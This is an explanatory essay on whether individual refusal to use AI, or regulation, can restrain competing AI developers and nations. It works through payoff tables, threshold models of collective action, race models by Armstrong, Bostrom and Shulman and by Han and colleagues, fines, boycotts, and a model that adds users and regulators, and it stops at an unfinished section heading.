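# Refusing to use AI, or regulating it, when developers and nations race

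## The problem and its basic terms

Refusing to use artificial intelligence (AI) and regulating it are two ways people try to slow the technology down or make its developers more careful. A person can refuse without any government action, by no longer using or paying for AI products, and may urge others to do the same. Regulation binds developers through laws or agreements between governments. Many supporters of regulation think refusal is futile on its own because AI companies and the countries they work in compete, so whatever one gives up another will take. People who refuse answer that the companies need their customers' money, and that a customer can act today while a law may take years.

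Much of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Two of them are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### What one cancellation would have to do

Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus might cancel in the hope of slowing AI. For that to work, OpenAI has to notice the missing revenue and invest less because of it, the lower investment has to slow the training of new models, and rivals must not make up for the slowdown.

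A subscriber who cancels ChatGPT Plus deprives OpenAI of $240 a year. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT through consumer and business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that the company expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026. If a million Plus subscribers cancelled for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million, or about 0.7% of that revenue. Sales to businesses overtook sales to consumers in the third quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A refuser who can influence an employer's purchasing therefore matters much more than one who cancels a personal subscription.

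Investment depends only loosely on revenue. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more in cash than it takes in during 2026. Its total spending would be roughly $80 billion, with customers covering less than half and investors covering the rest. It ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), and has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. A company in that position can absorb a dip in sales for some time.

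However, investors pay for the sales they expect later, so a small disappointment could be expensive. In October and November 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue (current subscriptions and usage projected over a year) stood still at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. Share prices fell when the news came out. An analyst in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* attributed the whole autumn's sell-off to fears that weak AI revenue would reduce investment. OpenAI had already cut its latest funding round from a planned $30 billion to $20 billion, and it still expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027. But people familiar with its finances blamed the flat sales largely on the poor debut of a new model, GPT-6.2, so the episode is evidence about how investors respond to lost revenue, not about whether refusers could cause such a loss.

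Less investment does not necessarily slow training, either. Much of the money goes to computing capacity, both to train models and to run them for customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). When customers leave, they free some of the capacity that served them, and a company short of money can cut spending on customer service capacity or marketing before it cuts spending on its next model.

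Replacement occurs when another buyer, seller or country fills the gap left by one party's restraint. Business spending on AI moved easily between developers in 2026. Mint reports that among some 120,000 companies using tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half by September. Capital can move as well. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing in November, while OpenAI was still trying to close its smaller round. These customers and investors weren't boycotting anyone, but a boycotter's money could move in the same way.

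### Kinds of refusal

Individual refusal is a person's decision not to use or pay for AI, made without any rule that binds others. The narrow form is a supplier boycott, in which people refuse one company's AI but can still use a rival's, as in the 2026 QuitGPT campaign against ChatGPT. The broad form is abstention, which means refusing a whole class of AI products, whoever makes them.

Replacement affects boycotts and abstention differently. A boycotter who switches from ChatGPT to Claude still deprives OpenAI of revenue, and having an alternative makes it easier to leave, which helps the boycott grow. For someone who wants less AI, the same switch achieves close to nothing. Abstaining avoids giving the money directly to a rival, but other people may still take up what the abstainer leaves, and going without AI is a greater sacrifice than switching.

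That sacrifice creates a problem of free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without giving anything up oneself. If refusal did make AI safer, people who had kept their subscriptions would be just as safe as those who had canceled them. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the refusing to others. Economists and political scientists call a situation a collective action problem when everyone would gain if all held back, but each person gains by not holding back.

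How bad the problem is depends on who has to cooperate. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models adherence to AI ethics guidelines as a dilemma of this sort, with strategies spreading through a population partly by chance. Cooperation did best when groups were small, cooperating required little sacrifice, and people thought the risk of failure was high. There are few frontier developers, which favours agreement among them. ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers are a large group, although some of them would lose very little by giving up a chatbot.

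### Two developers, care or haste

Developers face a collective action problem of their own, which a small table can illustrate. Suppose developers A and B each choose either care (thorough testing, and delay if the results warrant it) or haste. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's number first.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
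| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty, because haste gets A to the market first. If A expects B to be hasty, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being hasty. A therefore does better by being hasty in both cases. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest picture of race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to go faster or take less care because the others may.

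Trusting B to be careful does not give A a reason to be careful too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, give a general test: a developer should be careful if care has the higher expected value, given the probability *p* that the other developer will be careful. With the numbers above, care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and haste is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Haste is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will be careful.

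If the 4 is lowered to 2.5 for both developers and nothing else changes, haste is worth 2 + 0.5*p*, and care is worth more once *p* exceeds two-thirds. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. A developer who trusts the other to be careful does better by being careful too, getting 3 rather than 2.5. That trust has to be fairly strong, because at even odds haste is still slightly better, by 2.25 to 2. Mutual haste also remains stable, because a developer who expects haste still does better by being hasty, so two companies that would both rather be careful can remain hasty if they distrust each other.

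Askell and colleagues name three things that could lower the hasty developer's payoff of 4: customers, liability for harm, and regulation. Suppose, in the original table, that customers leave a hasty developer for a careful one, moving 1.5 points from the first to the second. The hasty developer then gets 2.5 instead of 4, and its careful rival gets 2.5 instead of 1. Each developer now does better by being careful, even without a new law. It gets 3 rather than 2.5 if the other is careful, and 2.5 rather than 2 if the other is hasty. A supplier boycott aims at roughly this. But it works only if customers can tell which developer is careful, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most can, since outsiders have great trouble judging the safety of a complex model. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. And if both developers are hasty, customers have no careful rival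 to reward.

A rule that applies to every developer works even if customers have no such knowledge. If a regulator takes 1.5 points from every hasty developer in the original table, whatever its rival does, a hasty developer gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a hasty one. A careful developer gets 3 and 1, so care is the better choice in both cases. This creates a level playing field, in which every competitor has the same safety duties and none loses its position by being careful. A column in the Financial Express argues for regulation because every company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious one.

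The rule has to cover everyone and be enforced effectively, and both are difficult. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate, so national rules may lead governments to compete to attract them. The regulator also has to detect when developers are moving too fast, which means measuring risks that developers themselves understand poorly. The Financial Express column adds that expensive compliance could shut out smaller competitors. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

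Industries have sometimes policed themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, one for nuclear power and one for chemicals, and report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation. They suggest this is because a government regulator backs it and can impose real sanctions.

The table leaves out a good deal, though formal race models partly make up for this by including the probabilities of winning and of disaster. For instance, the table allows each developer only one choice. Real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to a rival's rushing by rushing themselves, which generally makes cooperation easier. It is therefore useful to distinguish unilateral restraint (slowing or stopping whatever competitors do) from conditional restraint (slowing or stopping only if, or only as long as, named competitors do the same). Conditional restraint protects a developer from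 ending up with the payoff of 1, provided it can see what its rivals are doing. The payoff of 4 may also be too high. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, and where that is true, developers gain less by rushing.

### How refusal could spread

Users, unlike developers, have no regulator to make them all hold back together. They may have a collective norm, which is a shared expectation about using AI that people enforce through approval and disapproval rather than law. A norm affects how hard it is to refuse AI. Someone who would feel foolish as the only person in the office without a chatbot may feel comfortable if nineteen colleagues also go without one.

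*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how such decisions combine in a group. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter used the example of a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to giving up AI. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 quits alone, which leads the person with threshold 1 to quit. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to quit, and this continues until all 100 have quit.

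If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person quits as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to quit, so the movement ends with one participant. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition for a movement to reach the whole group. Until everyone has joined, the people whose thresholds are at or below the current number of participants must outnumber those participants. The altered group fails this condition at one participant, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

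A failed campaign is therefore poor evidence that few people cared. The other 99 may have been willing to join, and an organiser who finds one person ready to go second can restart the process.

Real groups are probably less brittle than the example. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people occasionally act before their threshold was met, or fail to act after it, small gaps stopped the spread less reliably, and some movements started without a committed instigator. Another difficulty is that people respond only to what they can see. People in a crowded square can see how many others have joined, but they won't know that someone has cancelled a subscription unless that person mentions it.

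### Which race, and which aim

"The AI race" can mean at least three contests. Developers race for customers, so refusing to use AI affects that contest directly. They also race to build the most capable model, but investors provide much of the money, and a drop in sales affects that contest only through the loose links described above. States race for economic and military advantage, and a government that sees AI as a matter of national security may keep funding it however few people subscribe to chatbots. The contests overlap. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) notes that near-term races, such as those over military uses, could affect the longer race towards advanced AI. The distinction also matters for regulation, because a law that puts companies selling in one country on equal terms does not bind a rival state.

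People also refuse for different reasons. Some want to slow AI as a whole, which requires that every step in the chain works and that no rival fills the gap. Others want to change one company's conduct, which requires much less. The loss only has to matter enough to the company that it gives way, even if a competitor grows in the meantime. The following sections cover how well refusal serves each aim and whether a common rule would have done better in each case.

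Still others refuse because they do not want to pay for, or take part in, something they think is wrong. A person who cancels her subscription for this reason has achieved her aim even if OpenAI never notices and a rival signs up two new customers.

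## Models of a race between AI developers

Formal race models derive their payoffs from the chances of winning and of disaster, rather than using invented numbers like those in the payoff table. Much of the later work builds on two of these models. One comes from a short paper by three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other is by The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors, who have extended it repeatedly since 2019.

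### A race that only one team can win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer of them.

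Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if *μ* is 10 but outweighs any difference in ability if *μ* is 0.5.

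Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

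*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and a chance of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] when *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] when *μ* is above it.

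When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins. If it leads the runner-up by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, because the runner-up then no longer gains by choosing a lower safety level. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* is below *e*. If *μ* is larger, the formula has an added term, (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ].

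Armstrong and colleagues plot these risks for two and five teams, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. At *μ* = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

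In this model, having more teams and more enmity between them raises the risk. The paper's surprising result is that the risk also rises when teams know about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, while teams without this knowledge do neither.

Extra teams can, however, make the race slightly safer if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When *μ* and *e* are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

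The formulas can also be used to test whether rivals cancel out one team's restraint. If one of five fully hostile teams leaves the race, and the teams know no capabilities, the risk in the table falls from 60% to 50%. A team can also stay in the race and commit to complete safety (*s* = 1). With two fully hostile teams and *μ* = 1, both normally choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one commits to complete safety and the other knows it, the other wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, where *s* is its own safety level. Its expected payoff, *s*(1 − *s*²/2), is highest at about *s* = 0.82. It becomes more careful because it can now win two races in three without cutting safety further, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

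The committed team also gains. Before committing, it won half the time and caused a disaster in half of those wins, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Now it wins a third of the time, always safely, for an expected payoff of 0.33. But once the rival has become more careful, the committed team could get 0.41 by dropping to the rival's level of safety, so the promise has to be hard to break. A rule that imposed complete safety on both teams would remove the remaining 12% risk of disaster.

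### When haste is a problem

Teams in that model choose their precautions once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead spreads the race over *W* rounds of development. In each round, a developer can be careful, which costs something and advances it at speed 1, or hasty, which costs nothing and advances it at a higher speed *v*. The developers share a market income *b* in every round, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize *B*, and developers that finish together split it. A developer that is hasty in every round has a probability *r* of a setback that makes it lose everything. The risk is half as large if it is hasty in half the rounds.

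Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study which behaviour spreads among developers over time. They simulate a population of 100 developers that copy one another rather than work out the best strategy. The more a developer earns, the more likely others are to copy it.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than market income. With a typical setting of *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100 and *b* = 4, the prize is worth 100 a round and the whole market only 4. Market income and the cost of care can then be left out, which simplifies the calculation.

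Two careful developers each earn *B*/2*W* a round. Two hasty ones finish *v* times sooner but risk a setback, so each earns (1 − *r*)*vB*/2*W*. Care is therefore better for the pair when

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

However, when a careful developer meets a hasty one, the hasty one takes the whole prize and earns (1 − *r*)*vB*/*W*, while the careful one earns almost nothing. Care spreads through the population only if it does better against an even mix of careful and hasty rivals, which requires

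*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. If haste makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Chance of a setback, at *v* = 1.5 | Better for the developers | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 (compliance zone) | Care | Care |
| 0.33 to 0.78 (dilemma zone) | Care | Haste |
| Below 0.33 (innovation zone) | Haste | Haste |

Only the dilemma zone is a collective action problem. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should enforce care only there. Developers are already careful in the compliance zone, and in the innovation zone a rule would harm them more than the setbacks it prevents.

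That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the model measures welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which racers share the damage from a setback, and the thresholds for short races stayed the same, but neither version includes users or bystanders. If haste can hurt them, care is better for society at lower risks than the model implies, and part of the innovation zone belongs in the dilemma zone. On the other hand, the model produces more haste than one would expect, because it assumes that a careful developer doesn't inherit the prize when its hasty rival has a setback.

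More competitors make the dilemma worse because a larger group is more likely to include a hasty developer that wins. As the group grows, the dilemma zone expands upwards until the compliance zone disappears.

Being careful only as long as a rival is careful does little in a short race. Han and colleagues include a strategy that is careful in the first round and then copies its rival. Such strategies usually help cooperation, but here a hasty rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it to the finish, because both then move at the same speed.

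A long race can have the opposite problem, with developers taking too much care. When the prize is remote, developers compete mainly for market income, and the model includes a chance that users discover a developer's haste and reject its product for that round. Suppose *b* = 4, the cost of care is 1, *v* = 1.5 and the chance of discovery is one half. Two careful developers earn 1 each per round, and two hasty ones earn 1.5 each before setbacks, so haste is better for both if the chance of a setback is below a third. Care still spreads, because when users catch a hasty developer, its careful rival gets the entire market for that round. Han and colleagues argue that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, again counting only the developers' interests.

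### Sanctions, rewards and promises

Hasty developers win by being faster, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions that slow them down. A careful developer imposes the sanction after seeing its rival's haste, and loses some speed by doing so. In practice, the sanction might be reporting misconduct or refusing to share research.

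Sanctions help in the dilemma zone even when they slow the developer imposing them as much as the hasty one. Suppose *v* = 1.5 and a sanction reduces both developers' speeds by 1.125, three-quarters of *v*. The setback risk above which the sanctioning strategy beats haste then falls from 0.78 to about 0.56. If the sanction stops both developers completely, the strategy beats haste throughout the zone.

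But sanctioning has its own free-rider problem. When no hasty developers are around, careful developers who never punish anyone do just as well as the punishers. They can gradually replace the punishers, and then hasty developers return. The simulated population keeps repeating this cycle rather than staying careful.

Sanctions can also be too effective. If a sanction cuts the hasty developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher now wins the race, whether or not haste was dangerous. In the innovation zone, such sanctions suppress risk-taking that would have left the developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

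Rewards don't suppress haste in the innovation zone. A developer who uses them gives up some speed to make a careful rival faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If the reward adds 3 to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, the threshold at which the rewarding strategy beats haste falls from 0.78 to 0.44. Rewarders always remain rare, because careful developers who accept rewards without giving any do better, but rewarders still help care to spread while they last. In the dilemma zone, sanctions are usually more effective, except where rewards slow the giver a lot but speed up the rival even more. Han and colleagues therefore favour sanctions when a technology is known to be dangerous and rewards when nobody knows yet.

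Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, concedes that the model needs estimates of the risk and of how much speed developers gain through haste, which regulators of a new technology usually lack early on. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that doesn't require these estimates. Two developers may agree before a race to be careful. A developer's partner or an outside institution sanctions it only if it signs the agreement and then breaks it. A developer that openly refuses to sign faces no sanction for being hasty.

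In the dilemma zone, the successful strategy is to be careful only towards partners who sign the agreement and hasty towards everyone else, so a developer that refuses to sign loses its chance to exploit a careful rival. When risk is low, open refusal wins and beneficial haste continues. When risk is high, developers are careful even without an agreement. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) reports that unconditional sanctions reduce haste in both the dilemma zone and the innovation zone, while sanctions tied to promises largely confine the reduction to the dilemma zone.

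The scheme depends on punishing developers who break their promises. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers make a promise and then break it. The simulations also leave the public out of the welfare measure, so they show that promises spare developers unnecessary rules, but not that outsiders are safe when a developer declines to promise anything.

### Networks with a few dominant developers

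In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to face every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about a thousand developers on networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. Giving every developer the same number of neighbours, either four or eight, changes very little. Haste becomes much rarer on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few. The dilemma zone in short races shrinks but doesn't disappear.

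In short races, the best-connected developers, or hubs, tend to be careful, and others follow them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the hubs always careful, haste fell sharply across the network. In long races, one always-careful developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population careful, even where haste would have earned the population more.

This is the most encouraging result for unilateral restraint in Han's line of work, because rivals imitate the restrained developer instead of taking its place. But hubs earn more because they take part in more contests, and others copy them for their high earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results looked much like those for equal networks. The few frontier developers also nearly all compete with one another, which resembles the fully connected population, where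 the dilemma is as large as before.

### Fines, and boycotts as fines

In the payoff table, haste earns a developer one point more than care, whatever its rival does. Suppose that a regulator fines hasty developers an amount *F* and detects haste with probability *p*. The expected fine is *pF*, so a developer that goes by its average payoff will be careful when

*pF* > 1.

If the regulator detects one case in four, the fine must exceed 4 to make care the better choice. A fine of 5 reduces the expected payoff from haste by 1.25. A developer facing a careful rival then gets 2.75 from haste and 3 from care, while one facing a hasty rival gets 0.75 from haste and 1 from care.

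If detection is rare, fines must be very large to deter haste, but a company can't pay more than it has. In the table, a hasty developer earns 4 if its rival is careful and 2 if both are hasty. If the fine can take everything the developer earned but no more, the regulator has to detect more than a quarter of cases to deter haste when the rival is careful, and more than half when the rival is hasty. Setting the fine higher than the developer can pay adds no deterrence, so the regulator can only improve deterrence by detecting more cases.

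A customer boycott can act as a similar fine. Let *L* be the number of points a hasty developer loses in a boycott, and *q* the chance that customers recognise haste. Rushing gains a developer one point, so it does better by being careful when *qL* > 1. Even if customers always recognise haste, the boycott has to take away more than one point.

If rushing a release were worth $1 billion to OpenAI, about 4.2 million ChatGPT Plus subscribers, each paying $240 a year, would have to leave for a year to cancel the gain. This assumes they would be certain to notice the rush. If the chance of their noticing were one in four, about 16.7 million would have to be willing to leave. The real numbers would be higher, because OpenAI saves the cost of serving people who leave.

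Customers may also boycott careful developers by mistake. If they do so with probability *m*, the condition becomes (*q* − *m*)*L* > 1. If customers recognise half of all haste but also mistake a quarter of careful developers for hasty ones, the loss must exceed 4 instead of 2. If they are only guessing, *q* equals *m*, and no boycott is large enough to make care the better choice. A campaign that targets a company for its politics or fame likewise fails to discourage haste, however much money it costs the company.

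Refusing to use AI doesn't work like a fine, because it takes revenue from careful and hasty developers alike, so the hasty ones stay one point ahead. It could still slow AI by shrinking the market, but it gives no developer a reason to be more careful than its rivals.

In Han's model, users reject the product of a developer they catch being hasty, which is close to a boycott. This makes care spread in long races but has practically no effect in short ones, because the income that users can withhold is tiny compared with the prize. The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 don't depend on the chance of discovery, and Han and colleagues got the same result when users stayed away for the rest of the race. A boycott is therefore a plausible penalty for developers that depend on sales. It is much weaker against developers whose investors are paying for a chance to dominate the industry, unless the lost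 sales frighten those investors.

### What changes when the assumptions do

The models above assume that the finish line is known and that developers have comparable prospects, and the modelers chose the payoffs themselves. Since 2025, researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that has no finish line. Two firms raise their capabilities at any speed up to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge covers, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

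Two equally advanced firms can race, or they can pace themselves and advance only as fast as safety does. Pacing forever is worth more to both than racing forever if the effective rate of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year (*α* − *β* = 10%), and safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5). Pacing then reduces growth by 5 percentage points, so it is better for both firms if the effective rate of disaster from racing is above 5% a year.

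Whether the firms pace themselves depends on the level of risk. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the assurance game. At high risk, pacing is the only stable outcome, even without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would pace themselves at lower levels of risk.

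Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress builds a bigger lead before its rival responds. This appears to contradict the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, but Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, so information about capabilities gives them a reason to take risks and no way to retaliate. Frontier developers release new models repeatedly and react to each other's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setup. That favours openness about companies' internal capabilities, at least where firms are trying to restrain one another.

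Researchers have been slower to drop the assumption that competitors are equal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) still has two identical players, and lists this among its limitations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between two states with unequal capabilities. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

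Another simplification is to assume that safety work slows developers down but that they never run short of resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance that its arrival is catastrophic, depending on the size of the market. By the same logic, a boycott that drained money from the whole industry would delay advanced AI, but it could raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, since some of the lost money might have gone to safety.

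*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. It compares restraint by one company with a common rule for all three. When all three race, they take 18 months and run a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for the three of them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts that pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less. A rule that makes every company spend a quarter of its computing on safety, but doesn't limit speed, is also less effective, leaving the risk at 54%.

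Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusts how strongly the companies respond to the prize until they choose to put half their computing into research, so the fast race is an assumption of the model. Gan uses the model to estimate how much a shared rule would achieve if companies do race that hard. When one competitor eases off, its rivals do too, as in the two-team example above, but not enough to match what a shared rule achieves.

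People may not follow these calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play for money in a version of Han's race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

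At that speed, the three maximum risks fall in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. In a model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to the experiment, safe choices likewise prevail at 90%. Yet players with a 90% maximum risk didn't choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those with a 60% maximum. Their rivals' behaviour mattered more. When players were level with their rival and had just made a safe choice, their odds of choosing the unsafe option in the next round were roughly 80% higher if the rival had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

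Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis of rivals' behaviour, and they warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect. Volunteers in a short online game are also a poor stand-in for company boards. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than the people did, so they are no better a substitute. Still, the experiment with people is a reason to doubt that *pF* > 1 is sufficient in practice. Making the maximum risk of losing everything one and a half times as high made no detectable difference, but players did respond to what they saw their rivals do. A fine or a boycott may therefore work better if it visibly stops the first hasty developer before the others react.

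## A model that adds users and regulators

The race models treat users and regulators as fixed quantities, such as the chance of discovery or the size of a fine. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) lets both groups change their behaviour, which makes it possible to study whether users' refusal can replace regulation or whether each works better with the other. Han is a co-author, and the paper uses evolutionary game theory, as his race models do.

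### Three groups and what they earn

In each encounter, one user meets one developer and one regulator. The user adopts the developer's AI or refuses it. The developer complies with safety rules or ignores them. The regulator enforces the rules or saves money by not enforcing them.

In the setting that Alalawi and colleagues use most, adopting a safe product is worth 4 to the user, adopting an unsafe one is worth *ε* times that, and refusing is worth 0. A user who adopts an unsafe product therefore gains 0.8 when *ε* = 0.2 and loses 0.4 when *ε* = −0.1.

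The developer earns 4 from each adoption. Complying costs it 0.5 even if nobody adopts. If it sells an unsafe product and the regulator enforces the rules, it pays a fine of 1.5. The regulator also receives 4 whenever the user adopts, because its funding depends on how widely people use AI. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an offender costs another 0.5.

Strategies again spread by imitation, but members copy only others in their own group. The copying is noisy. In simulations with 100 members per group, a member copies a peer earning 4 more only about 60% of the time. For very large groups, Alalawi and colleagues use equations in which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the group's average.

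With these payoffs alone, regulation fails. The regulator gets its 4 from adoption whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcing only costs it money. Regulators stop enforcing, and developers then save 0.5 by ignoring the rules. Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still slightly useful to them and refuse it if it harms them. A higher fine makes no difference, because no regulator imposes it.

### The cycle under blind trust

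One remedy is for governments to reward regulators for each violation they catch. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, and every user adopts AI whatever the regulator does. The other two groups then go round in a cycle:

1. Many developers ignore the rules, so catching them pays and regulators begin to enforce.
2. Once enforcement is common, the fine outweighs the cost of safety and developers comply.
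3. Regulators now find few violations and earn few rewards, so they stop enforcing.
4. Developers no longer expect a fine and go back to unsafe products.

The payoffs determine the turning points. Developers do better by complying when 1.5 times the share of enforcing regulators exceeds 0.5, so more than a third of regulators must enforce. Regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers break the rules. In the equations for large groups, the shares therefore circle around two-thirds of developers complying and one-third of regulators enforcing, which are also the averages over a full cycle.

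Doubling the fine to 3 would halve average enforcement, to a sixth, and leave average compliance at two-thirds, because regulators would relax enforcement sooner. Raising compliance requires a larger reward for regulators. If they earned 5 for each violator they caught, after the cost of punishment, 90% of developers would comply on average.

In the simulations with 100 members per group, AI adoption never became common when unsafe AI harmed users, however much regulators earned for catching offenders.

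### Refusing unless the regulator has a good record

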